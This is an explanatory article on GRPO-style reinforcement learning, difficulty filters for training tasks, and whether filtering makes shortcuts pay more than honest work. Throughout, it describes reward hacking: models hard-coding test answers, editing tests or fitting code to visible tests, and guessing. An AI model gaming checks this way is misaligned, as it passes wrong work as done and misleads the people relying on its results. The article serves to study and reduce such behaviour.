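# Training on tasks a model solves only sometimes, and whether it makes shortcuts pay better

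## Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and the question about shortcuts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a score (the reward), and an update makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text, to improve its work on mathematics, programming and longer jobs with tools. The score for these tasks usually comes from another program instead of a person, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

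The automatic check is called the verifier. It may compare a final answer with an answer key, run the model's code against unit tests (small programs that each check one expected result), or be a second language model acting as judge. It usually outputs 1 for accepted or 0 for rejected. Verifiers can wrongly reject or wrongly accept a response. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite judge models that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Developers tolerate these errors because automatic checking is inexpensive enough to allow an enormous number of attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes computing clusters that each run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (sealed-off environments in which a model can execute code) at once.

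### One task, sixteen attempts

In each training step, the model attempts every task in a batch several times. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. Rollouts on the same task differ because the model produces text in small pieces (tokens) and picks each one at random, weighted by probability. The verifier grades every rollout. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable, and the adjusted model attempts the next batch.

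"Better" needs a yardstick. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which does without that network and compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task. The result of the comparison is the group-relative advantage:

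advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts; by 2026 the usual size was 8 or 16, a convention more than a calculation, according to Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Take 16 attempts at one problem, of which the verifier accepts a single one. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the accepted attempt gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the fifteen rejected ones gets −0.26. If the verifier accepts eight, each success gets 1 and each failure −1. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use these two cases to show how much weight a rare success carries. The formula fills in the rest:

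| Accepted, out of 16 | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt | Standard deviation of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none rejected | 0 |

The last column matters more than it may seem. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group points from its rejected rollouts towards its accepted ones, and that the group's standard deviation scales this update. A lone success or failure therefore gets more weight than any other single rollout in the table, but the group as a whole produces the largest update when half its attempts succeed.

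The top and bottom rows give no push. When all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, there is no difference between them for the model to learn from. Every attempt has the same reward, which is also the average, so each advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same holds for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but skips the division.

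A task's pass rate, p, is the share of the model's attempts that the verifier accepts. If the attempts are independent, a group of G of them is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts, that is about 1 in 33,000 at a pass rate of 50%, 19% at a pass rate of 10%, and 85% at a pass rate of 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum because, even if nobody selects tasks, the model learns from those it solves only sometimes. Developers often go further and filter out the other tasks.

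In standard GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. If a model makes an error partway through its reasoning and then happens to pick the right option, the update raises the probability of the error along with everything else. Wang and colleagues call the part of the learning signal that comes from guessing instead of reasoning spurious advantage. The formula can't separate the two because its only input is whether the checker accepted the answer.

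### What the verifier accepts and what the task asks for

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a month and a year and returns the number of days in that month. The model can see three tests: January 2023 should give 31, April 2023 should give 30, and February 2023 should give 28. The verifier runs only these three tests.

One rollout produces a correct program, including the rule for leap years. A second hard-codes the answers to the three tests, 31, 30 and 28, in one line each. A third produces a real attempt at a solution but leaves out leap years. All three programs pass the tests, so the rollouts get the same reward.

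The three-line program is a shortcut, meaning any way of getting an attempt accepted without doing the task as intended. Other shortcuts include guessing on a multiple-choice question, rewriting the tests, and breaking a rule in the instructions. A false positive is an attempt that the verifier accepts although it is wrong or breaks the rules. The three-line program is one, and so is the program that omits leap years, though the model took no shortcut in writing it. A shortcut that the verifier rejects is not a false positive. Lucky guesses are harder to classify because the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi treat a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

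Reward hacking occurs when a model learns during training to collect reward through flaws in the reward instead of by doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term in much this sense, for models that settle on unintended solutions with a high reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from a proxy, which is used in training. The pair is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a household robot wants three rooms clean but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

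Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the agent may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is safe in this sense only when it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. A finite list of unit tests rarely ranks behaviours that accurately. However, the theorem does not establish whether a given training run will find a proxy's flaw.

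*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists the forms such flaws take with coding agents. In the tasks it covers, a model must repair a bug in a real software project, and tests check the final state of the code. An agent can pass by looking up the original repair, altering the tests, or fitting its code to the tests it can see. The Qwen Team regards these hacks as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests, while hacking comes from an agent actively looking for a way to avoid the work. Both reinforce the wrong behaviour during training.

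A checker's verdict alone can't distinguish a shortcut from an honest mistake. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests, but kept 30% of each problem's tests hidden, up to ten. Code that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones looked like the three-line program above, but sometimes it was an honest solution that missed an edge case or ran too slowly. In three other cases, an agent's rule of thumb passed both sets of tests without solving the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues ended up relying mostly on language models as judges, with people reviewing the cases that the judges or the other checks flagged.

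### The pass rate as a mixture

The comparison between shortcuts and honest work needs three more quantities, each for one task and one model at one moment in training. The honest success rate, h, is the chance that the verifier accepts an honest attempt. The shortcut success rate, s, is the chance that it accepts a shortcut attempt. The shortcut share, q, is the share of attempts in which the model takes the shortcut. The pass rate is then a weighted average:

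p = qs + (1 − q)h

Both h and s measure acceptance, so the program that forgot leap years counts towards h.

If the model takes the shortcut in four of the 16 attempts in the earlier group and works honestly in the other twelve, and the verifier accepts three attempts of each kind, then q is 0.25, s is 0.75, h is 0.25, and p is 0.375. Each of the six accepted attempts gets an advantage of 1.29, whether or not it used the shortcut. A task on which the model never cheats and succeeds honestly 37.5% of the time would have the same pass rate, and the trainer's logs wouldn't reveal the difference because they show p but not q, s or h.

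Wang and colleagues use a closely related identity for guessing. In their version, the model either reasons its way to the right answer or, if it can't, may still reach it some other way. If a model can reason out a four-option question a fifth of the time and otherwise picks at random, its pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and half of its accepted attempts are lucky guesses.

The Qwen Team ran an automated review of its model's attempts at software repairs and found code fitted to the visible tests in 30% of them. Those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, against 60.0% for all attempts, so by the identity the remaining 70% must have passed about 63.6% of the time. These figures pool many tasks, however, and the model may have used the shortcut mainly on the hard ones, where honest work would have passed even less often. Some of the remaining attempts also contained other shortcuts. Establishing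 whether this shortcut passes less often than honest work would therefore require comparing s with h on the same tasks.

### The question

A difficulty filter is any rule for training mainly on tasks the current model solves only sometimes, so it selects tasks by p. It doesn't change the verifier, so if the three-line calendar program passes before the filter is added, it still passes afterwards. At first glance, then, a filter might speed up learning but seems unlikely to affect whether the model learns to cheat.

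That conclusion is premature, because s and h vary from task to task and the filter selects tasks by pass rate, which combines the two. A task can have a middling pass rate because the model sometimes solves it honestly, or because honest attempts always fail and a shortcut sometimes works. In the second case, every reward on that task goes to the shortcut. Changing the mix of tasks therefore changes how often training rewards each kind of behaviour, even if the verifier stays the same. And since the same parameters are used for every task, a habit rewarded on some tasks may appear on others.

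The comparison is less stark under GRPO than it sounds. Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward contribute no update anyway, so discarding them removes nothing the model would have learned from them. The filter does change how much of the training goes to each remaining task.

Suppose we train one copy of a model on a whole pool of tasks and another copy, with the same verifier, on only the tasks that pass a difficulty filter. Does the filter raise the relative payoff of shortcuts, defined as the average of s minus the average of h over the training tasks? And does the model trained on the filtered tasks take shortcuts more often as a result?

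Some writers expect training at the edge of a model's ability to produce more shortcuts. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), 1a3orn attributes them to something like desperation on tasks the model mostly fails, and *We need to RL less* discusses the same concern. Others report that moderate difficulty protects against shortcuts. In the experiments behind Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small model was slower to learn a planted shortcut when it could still make steady progress on the intended task.

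## How filters pick tasks the model solves only sometimes

### Replaying game levels

Before reasoning models existed, researchers built difficulty filters for agents that play small games, where a program can generate a practically endless supply of levels. A level is one configuration of the game, such as a maze with particular walls, a start and a goal. Each level has an identifying number, so the trainer can reuse it later. Researchers usually drew levels at random, regardless of what the agent could already do.

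Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed going back more often to the levels from which the agent seemed to have most left to learn. Their method keeps a list (the level buffer) of the levels the agent has played, with a score from the latest visit to each and a note of when that visit took place. Each episode, meaning one complete play of one level, then goes as follows:

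1. A weighted coin toss decides between a new level and an old one. The chance of an old one equals the share of the training levels the agent has already visited, so replay gradually takes over.
2. For a new level, the trainer picks at random among those the agent hasn't played. For an old one, it draws from the replay distribution, explained below.
3. The agent plays the level, and the optimizer learns from the episode in the ordinary way.
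4. The trainer gives the level a fresh score and records the time of the visit.

The score comes from the second network that PPO trains, which predicts how much reward to expect. At every step of the episode, the trainer compares the prediction with an estimate based on what happened afterwards. The value loss is the average size of the error over the episode, whether the predictions were too high or too low. Jiang and colleagues expected it to be largest at the edge of the agent's ability, which would let the trainer find those levels without anyone labeling them by difficulty. On a level far beyond the agent, every attempt fails, the network learns to predict failure, and the error is small. On a level the agent has just begun to solve, results vary, so the predictions stay inaccurate until the agent solves it consistently.

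The replay distribution mixes two considerations:

P_replay = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

P_S favours levels with high scores. It weights them by rank, so the top level gets 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, and a further setting controls how steeply the weights fall. P_C favours levels the agent hasn't visited for a long time, in proportion to the number of episodes since the last visit. This staleness term is needed because each score was measured at the last visit, and the agent has changed since. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much staleness counts.

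Suppose the buffer holds levels A, B and C, in descending order of score, and the agent last played them 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. P_S is then 55%, 27% and 18%, and P_C is 10%, 20% and 70%. If ρ is 0.3, the trainer replays A with probability 41%, B with 25% and C with 34%. C has a lower score than B but is more likely to be replayed because the agent last played it much longer ago.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on levels they had never seen. Replay gave significantly better results than random sampling in 10 of the 16 games.

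A large prediction error doesn't necessarily mean that the agent could have done better, however. It may only mean that the result was hard to predict. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, therefore scored levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent gets. An impossible level has zero regret, because the best achievable result is also failure. (Researchers have also proposed regret as a remedy for agents that learn the wrong goal.)

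Their version also changes step 3. The agent still plays new random levels so that the trainer can score them, but it learns only from replayed levels. The reason is theoretical. They treat training as a game between the agent and a teacher that picks the levels with the most regret. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's worst regret on any level is as small as possible. Learning from random levels too would weaken that guarantee. Learning only from replayed levels also worked better in practice, despite using less data, on unfamiliar mazes and on car-racing tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. However, the guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, and Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that nothing ensures training reaches one.

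In practice, the trainer also can't calculate regret directly, because it doesn't know the best achievable return on each level. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues therefore used two substitutes. Positive value loss counts only the prediction errors where the result was better than expected. MaxMC subtracts the predicted return from the best return the agent has achieved so far on the level.

### Mostly solved levels

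Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether these substitutes find the right levels by comparing them with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The factor p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and to about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

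Learnability is also the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. Bay and Yearick showed that the square root of this variance, the standard deviation, scales a GRPO update. Research on games and research on language models thus arrived at nearly the same quantity in different ways.

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and calculated all the scores for each. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability but was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered received scores similar to those at the edge of its ability. They think the prediction network is probably the cause. The robot perceives only part of its surroundings, so the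 network makes large errors even where the robot always succeeds.

They also examined the levels that each method had stored for replay, averaged over training:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Replay buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Random pool | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Chosen from that pool by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

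Together, the two columns show that the agent must solve most levels in the first buffer almost always and a minority almost never, with very few in between. If it solved every level 85% of the time, the mean learnability would be 0.13, but it is 0.01. The share of learnable levels was hardly higher in the replay buffers than in the random pool. These figures cover the two regret substitutes, not the original value loss of 2021, but they show that a method designed to find levels at the edge of an agent's ability can largely fail to find them.

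Rutherford and colleagues addressed this problem by measuring success rates directly. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, pauses training periodically, typically every 50 updates, and runs the current agent on several thousand random levels. For ordinary two-dimensional mazes and robot navigation, it keeps the 100 to 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The agent trains on those levels until the next pause, in some settings mixed half and half with random levels. The agent solved the chosen levels roughly half the time.

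Each trained agent was tested on 10,000 solvable levels, and the methods were compared on the levels where each agent did worst. On robot navigation, the methods performed about equally on average, but the agents trained by learnability did better on their worst levels. They matched agents trained with an idealized version of regret, which scored levels by failure rate, 1 − p, and used only levels known to be solvable. Without that restriction, scoring by failure rate did badly because it filled training with impossible levels. Learnability avoids this problem because its factor of p gives a score of zero to any level the agent never solves.

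The formula applies only to tasks with two outcomes. Monette and colleagues extended it to games with graded scores by using the variance of the returns. They also observe that such methods tend to work best if the agent still sees some unfiltered levels.

### Dynamic sampling and its price

Thousands of extra attempts take little compute in a simulated maze, but with language models, generating attempts takes a large part of the training compute. Most filters for reasoning models therefore reuse the rollouts that GRPO needs anyway.

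In plain GRPO, many of the attempts in a batch can produce no update, because every attempt in their group got the same score. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with groups of eight attempts. About 60% of the attempts fell in such groups early in training, and over 80% did later.

DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this through dynamic sampling, which *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) describes. The trainer draws more prompts than it needs, generates a group of attempts at each, and discards the groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. It continues until it has a full batch of mixed groups. It may try a discarded prompt again later, when the model has changed.

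Xu and Ding work out the price for a simplified version, in which the trainer keeps sampling a single prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. With probability p the first attempt passes, and the wait for a failure then takes 1/(1 − p) further attempts on average. With probability 1 − p the first attempt fails, and the wait for a success takes 1/p. The expected total is

p(1 + 1/(1 − p)) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

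The denominator is again learnability, so the tasks with the lowest learnability also need the most attempts. The total is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at a pass rate of 10%.

Dynamic sampling as Zhang and Stratos describe it discards whole groups instead, which leads to a different sum. If every prompt in the pool had the same pass rate p, the trainer would have to generate G/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) attempts for each mixed group of size G that it keeps:

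| Pass rate | Attempts until one success and one failure | Attempts per mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 16 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1/64 | 64 | 72 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 108 |

The gap between the columns is smaller than it seems, because a trainer that discards whole groups ends up with 16 usable attempts, while the other procedure may end up with as few as two. Both procedures need far more sampling for hard prompts than for moderately difficult ones. This extra sampling is easy to overlook in published results. Xu and Ding note that the "steps" reported for dynamic sampling are learning steps, and that sampling steps normally number several times as many, for example five times.

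Zhang and Stratos trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately with GRPO and DAPO and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. It scored 46.4% before training, 60.3% after GRPO and 61.8% after DAPO. The 1.5-point difference between the methods can't all be attributed to dynamic sampling, because DAPO makes other changes to GRPO too, such as a penalty for overlong answers. The difference is also uncertain, because the averages had standard deviations of 6.6 to 9.6 points over four repeated evaluations.

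Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They kept everything else in GRPO the same and refilled the batch until it contained only mixed groups. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 26.3% to 27.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 39.6% to 39.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Gains this small make sense if the discarded groups contributed nothing. Refilling the batch means more groups contribute to each update, but it doesn't favour a prompt solved half the time over one solved once.

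### Windows, caps and weights

Bae and colleagues then narrowed the range. The model makes 16 attempts at a prompt, and the trainer keeps the prompt only if the share of accepted attempts lies between two limits. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 28.4% with limits of 0.1 and 0.9 to 29.8% with 0.2 and 0.8 and 30.1% with 0.3 and 0.7, then fell to 29.9% with 0.4 and 0.6. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 41.8% with limits of 0.3 and 0.7, about two points more than without a filter.

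The order of the three tightest windows probably means little. AIME, one of the five benchmarks, has thirty questions, so a single question changes its score by 3.3 points and the overall average by two thirds of a point. The broader pattern, that all five symmetrical windows did better than no filter, is more convincing.

One-sided filters, which removed only the easy prompts or only the hard ones, all scored below the unfiltered run, at 23.8% to 25.9%. The filter that removed only groups in which every attempt failed scored 1.4 points lower than the unfiltered run, although those groups contribute no update. Bae and colleagues attribute the advantage of symmetrical windows to a balance between reinforcing good attempts and penalizing bad ones. Dropping only the failures tilts the refilled batch towards easy prompts, which fits that explanation, but differences of this size might also be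 chance.

They also give a theoretical argument. GRPO can include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty determines how far the best attainable model lies from the starting one. They relate that distance on a given prompt to p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate, so prompts with a pass rate of one half leave the most to learn. They state the formula as a lower bound, but at p = 0.5 the exact distance is slightly smaller when the penalty is strong, so it is safer to treat the formula as an approximation in that case.

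A tight window also speeds up learning, measured in updates. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the model beat plain GRPO's best result in less than half the steps. But the trainer had to discard so many groups to fill each batch that the whole run could take more time. The filter adapts as the model improves. The model in training kept failing on about half of its attempts at the selected prompts, while the same batches became steadily harder for the starting model.

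The trainer estimates the pass rate from only 16 attempts, so the limits are imprecise. With a window of 20% to 80%, a prompt with a true pass rate of 10% gets in about 7% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 20% gets in about 40% of the time.

Zhang and Stratos's ReNCE, a training method that directly contrasts the best attempts at a prompt with the rest of its group, centres its window below one half. It keeps prompts on which one to four of eight attempts succeed. If seven or eight succeed, it treats the prompt as mastered and never uses it again. The cap at one half raised ReNCE's average from 58.9% to 63.0%, but adding the same cap to DAPO barely changed its average, from 61.8% to 61.5%. Zhang and Stratos suggest that ReNCE has little to contrast when most attempts succeed, while GRPO's advantage formula already limits the influence of easy prompts.

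ReNCE gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.1 if the answer is in the required format, and it counts every attempt that ties for the highest reward in the group as a success. Taken literally, the published algorithm would therefore classify a prompt as mastered if the model gave eight wrong answers in the right format.

Other methods replace the limits with weights. Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate, p, generate only one attempt at a time, and choose prompts with a weight of √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05. A prompt with a pass rate of 50% is eleven times as likely to be chosen as one the model always or never solves, and about 1.6 times as likely as one with a pass rate of 10%. Their method, which also includes several other changes, had a single-answer accuracy of 56.0% on five competition benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. Accuracy by majority vote over 32 answers improved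 more, from 60.4% to 63.8%. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the weights.

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) weights prompts by pass rate, using a bell-shaped curve (a Beta distribution) that peaks at 50%. The stated aim is to keep some easy and hard prompts in training, so that the model doesn't forget simple skills and still sees difficult problems. But the chosen setting makes the curve so narrow, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, that a prompt with a pass rate of 30% gets about one six-thousandth of the weight of a prompt at 50%. In practice, this is close to keeping only prompts with pass rates near 50%, unless the pool runs short of them.

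DARE also improves the estimate of how often the model solves each prompt. Making fresh attempts at every prompt would take a lot of compute, so many filters rely on substitutes such as old results, similar prompts, or the model's own ratings of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues compared several of these with the failure rate in eight fresh attempts. Existing methods were off by more than 0.25 on average, while two independent sets of fresh attempts differed by only about 0.17. The errors grew after about 40 training steps, as the model grew less like the version that had produced the old results. Many prompts with an estimated pass rate of one half were actually much easier or harder. DARE reduces the error by giving more weight to old attempts that the current model would still be likely to produce.

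Better selection had a limited effect on the final result. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on prompts with a pass rate of about one half, as estimated in six different ways. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was between 67.9% and 69.8%, against 67.4% with random prompts, although most of the filtered runs reached their final accuracy faster. The complete DARE method reached 72.6%. It also gives hard prompts more attempts, some with a previous solution as a hint, and rewards shorter answers on easy prompts.

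*Logics-STEM* (2026), a technical report by Xu, Fang and colleagues at Alibaba, selects problems the model gets wrong, whether or not it ever solves them. The developers first train a model on worked solutions and then test it. They retrieve documents related to the problems it got wrong and use these to generate new problems for a second round of training, which uses either more worked solutions or reinforcement learning. Worked solutions can help even with problems the model never solves, but reinforcement learning can't start from such problems, so it depends on the model solving some of the new ones at least occasionally.

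### Solved half the time, or once in 64 tries

The methods that select by pass rate differ considerably in which tasks they favour:

| Method | Tasks it favours | Centre | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with regret substitutes | Large prediction errors or shortfalls | Intended: edge of ability; measured mean success: about 0.85 | Better than the original replay method on unfamiliar mazes and tracks |
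| Sampling For Learnability (Rutherford and colleagues) | Highest p(1 − p) | 0.5 | Better results on each agent's worst levels |
| Dynamic sampling | At least one success and one failure | None | 26.3% to 27.3% |
| Fixed window (Bae and colleagues) | 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 26.3% to 29.8%, or 30.1% |
| ReNCE (Zhang and Stratos) | Above 0, up to 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 58.9% to 63.0% from adding the cap |
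| Weighted sampling (Xu and Ding) | Weight √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05 | 0.5, broad | Not measured separately |
| DARE (Zhou and colleagues) | Bell-shaped weight | 0.5, narrow | 67.4% to 69.8% from selection alone, with its estimator |

The percentages come from different models and benchmarks, so they aren't comparable between rows.

Unlike the other filters, dynamic sampling accepts a range of pass rates that depends on the group size. The lowest pass rate it can accept is one in eight with eight attempts, and one in 64 with 64 attempts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. A prompt that the model solves once in 64 tries on average will yield a mixed group of that size about 64% of the time. The same prompt would pass a filter that requires a pass rate of 0.2 to 0.8 over 16 attempts about once in 11,000 groups.

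Both kinds of filter select tasks the model solves only sometimes, but they lead to very different training. In a group of 64 attempts with 32 successes, the update reinforces an average over the 32 successful attempts. With only one success, the update is about a quarter as large, but it reinforces only that attempt, whether the model solved the problem, guessed the answer or found a flaw in the verifier.

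## When a shortcut earns more than an honest attempt

The model learns from all its attempts over a training run, so one lucky shortcut doesn't determine what it learns. Shortcuts that pass make it more likely to take shortcuts, while shortcuts that fail and honest attempts that pass make it less likely to. A simplified model of training shows how these effects add up.

### One tendency for all tasks

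Assume that the model can work either honestly or by shortcut, and that a single tendency sets the shortcut share, q, on every task. The average reward over the training tasks is then

average reward = q × (average s) + (1 − q) × (average h)

Raising q by one percentage point changes the average reward by 0.01 × (average s − average h). The optimizer can't set q directly, because it works on the model's parameters. A common way to represent this is a number t that can take any value, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A small increase in t raises q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the average reward changes with t at the rate

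q(1 − q) × (average s − average h)

The difference in brackets is the relative payoff. Training makes the model take the shortcut more often if this payoff is positive and less often if it is negative. The factor q(1 − q) affects only how fast this happens. It is 0.25 when the model takes the shortcut in half of its attempts, 0.05 when it does so in 5%, and 0.001 when it does so in 0.1%. A shortcut the model has rarely tried therefore spreads slowly at first, even if its relative payoff is high, and the run may end before it becomes common.

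*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result, treating a model as a weighted mixture of any number of fixed strategies. Under idealized training, every strategy that earns less reward than the best one on the training tasks eventually disappears. The researchers then built such a mixture by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer as one of two characters. One character answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse, although both sets contained the same questions. After reinforcement learning on set A alone, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. Training had selected the character that refused B, even though the model could still have answered those questions. Because the researchers created both characters,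 the result shows that this kind of selection can happen, but it doesn't show that natural shortcuts are so cleanly separate from honest work.

The assumption of one shared tendency is also a simplification, though it has some support. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), a study of overlong reasoning, reports that answers grew longer even on questions the model always got right, where GRPO provides no learning signal.

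The other simplification is that s and h stay fixed, although training is meant to raise h. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) drops this assumption and tracks the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas q is a share of all attempts. The paper finds two influences on whether this share grows. First, training reinforces wrong answers that pass, and this effect gets stronger as they become more common. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also shift the balance between accepted errors and correct answers, in either direction. The net effect can change during a run, so the relative payoff describes only one point in training and doesn't establish the outcome.

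### Two pools of tasks

A filter changes which tasks enter the averages, but not any task's s or h. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, the shortcut works 30% of the time on every task, and the model takes it in 5% of its attempts.

| Number of tasks | h | Pass rate | s − h | Contribution to the pool's relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.965 | −0.7 | −0.35 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
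| 100 | 0.1 | 0.11 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.015 | +0.3 | +0.06 |

The last column adds up to −0.31, so honest work earns 0.31 more than the shortcut if the model trains on the whole pool. If tasks are filtered by their exact pass rates with a window of 0.2 to 0.8, only the 200 tasks with h = 0.5 remain, and honest work's advantage shrinks to 0.20. With a window of 0.02 to 0.2, only the 100 tasks with h = 0.1 remain, and the shortcut earns 0.20 more than honest work.

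The filter can have the opposite effect on a different pool. Suppose the pool has 100 tasks with h = 1, 200 with h = 0.5 and 700 with h = 0. The average h is 0.2, so the shortcut leads by 0.10 without a filter. The window of 0.2 to 0.8 removes the 700 tasks on which only the shortcut earned anything, and honest work then leads by 0.20.

The same calculation works for other filters, including the weights that Xu and Ding use in place of limits. Positive numbers mean that the shortcut earns more:

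| Filter | First pool (half mastered) | Second pool (mostly unsolvable) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31 | +0.10 |
| Pass rate 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Pass rate 0.02 to 0.2 | +0.20 | no tasks qualify |
| Pass rate up to 0.8 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Weight √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05 | −0.29 | −0.01 |

As long as shortcuts are rare, a task's pass rate is close to its h. A window centred on one half therefore keeps tasks that honest attempts solve about half the time, and a shortcut has to work more often than that to earn more than an honest attempt. With a window around 10%, the threshold is only about one time in ten. Whether filtering improves on the unfiltered pool depends on which tasks it removed.

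The choice of training tasks also changes with q, because pass rates include successful shortcuts. In the first pool, the 200 unsolvable tasks enter the window of 0.02 to 0.2 once q exceeds 6.7%, and the shortcut's lead then grows from 0.20 to 0.27. With the window of 0.2 to 0.8, selection instead counteracts a large rise in q. If q somehow reached 29%, failed shortcuts would pull the pass rate of the mastered tasks below 0.8, so these tasks would return to training and honest work's lead would grow to about 0.56.

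### What mastered tasks are good for

Honest work leads the shortcut by 0.31 in the first pool. A filter that removes only the 500 mastered tasks puts the shortcut ahead by 0.08.

Honest attempts at a mastered task always pass, so every rejected attempt is a failed shortcut. If one of 16 attempts fails this way, its advantage is −3.87. Filtering out mastered tasks as useless removes this penalty.

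The penalty applies only while the model still tries the shortcut on these tasks. Once it stops, every attempt passes and the group has no effect on training. If the model later returns to the shortcut, a mastered task can penalize it again, but only if the task is still in the pool. Dynamic sampling keeps mastered tasks in the pool, while ReNCE removes them permanently.

A shortcut that always works avoids the penalty. If s = 1 on every task in the first pool, honest work can at best tie with the shortcut, and only on mastered tasks. The shortcut leads by 0.39 without a filter, 0.50 with the window of 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.97 with the window of 0.02 to 0.2.

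Research on overlong answers offers a partial parallel. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that filtering out easy problems teaches models to associate reward with length, because the remaining problems need long solutions. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, they kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight. The model matched baseline accuracy on a mathematics competition with answers about half as long. However, training also cut off answers at 16,000 tokens, which penalizes length directly, so the easy problems may not be the only reason the answers got shorter.

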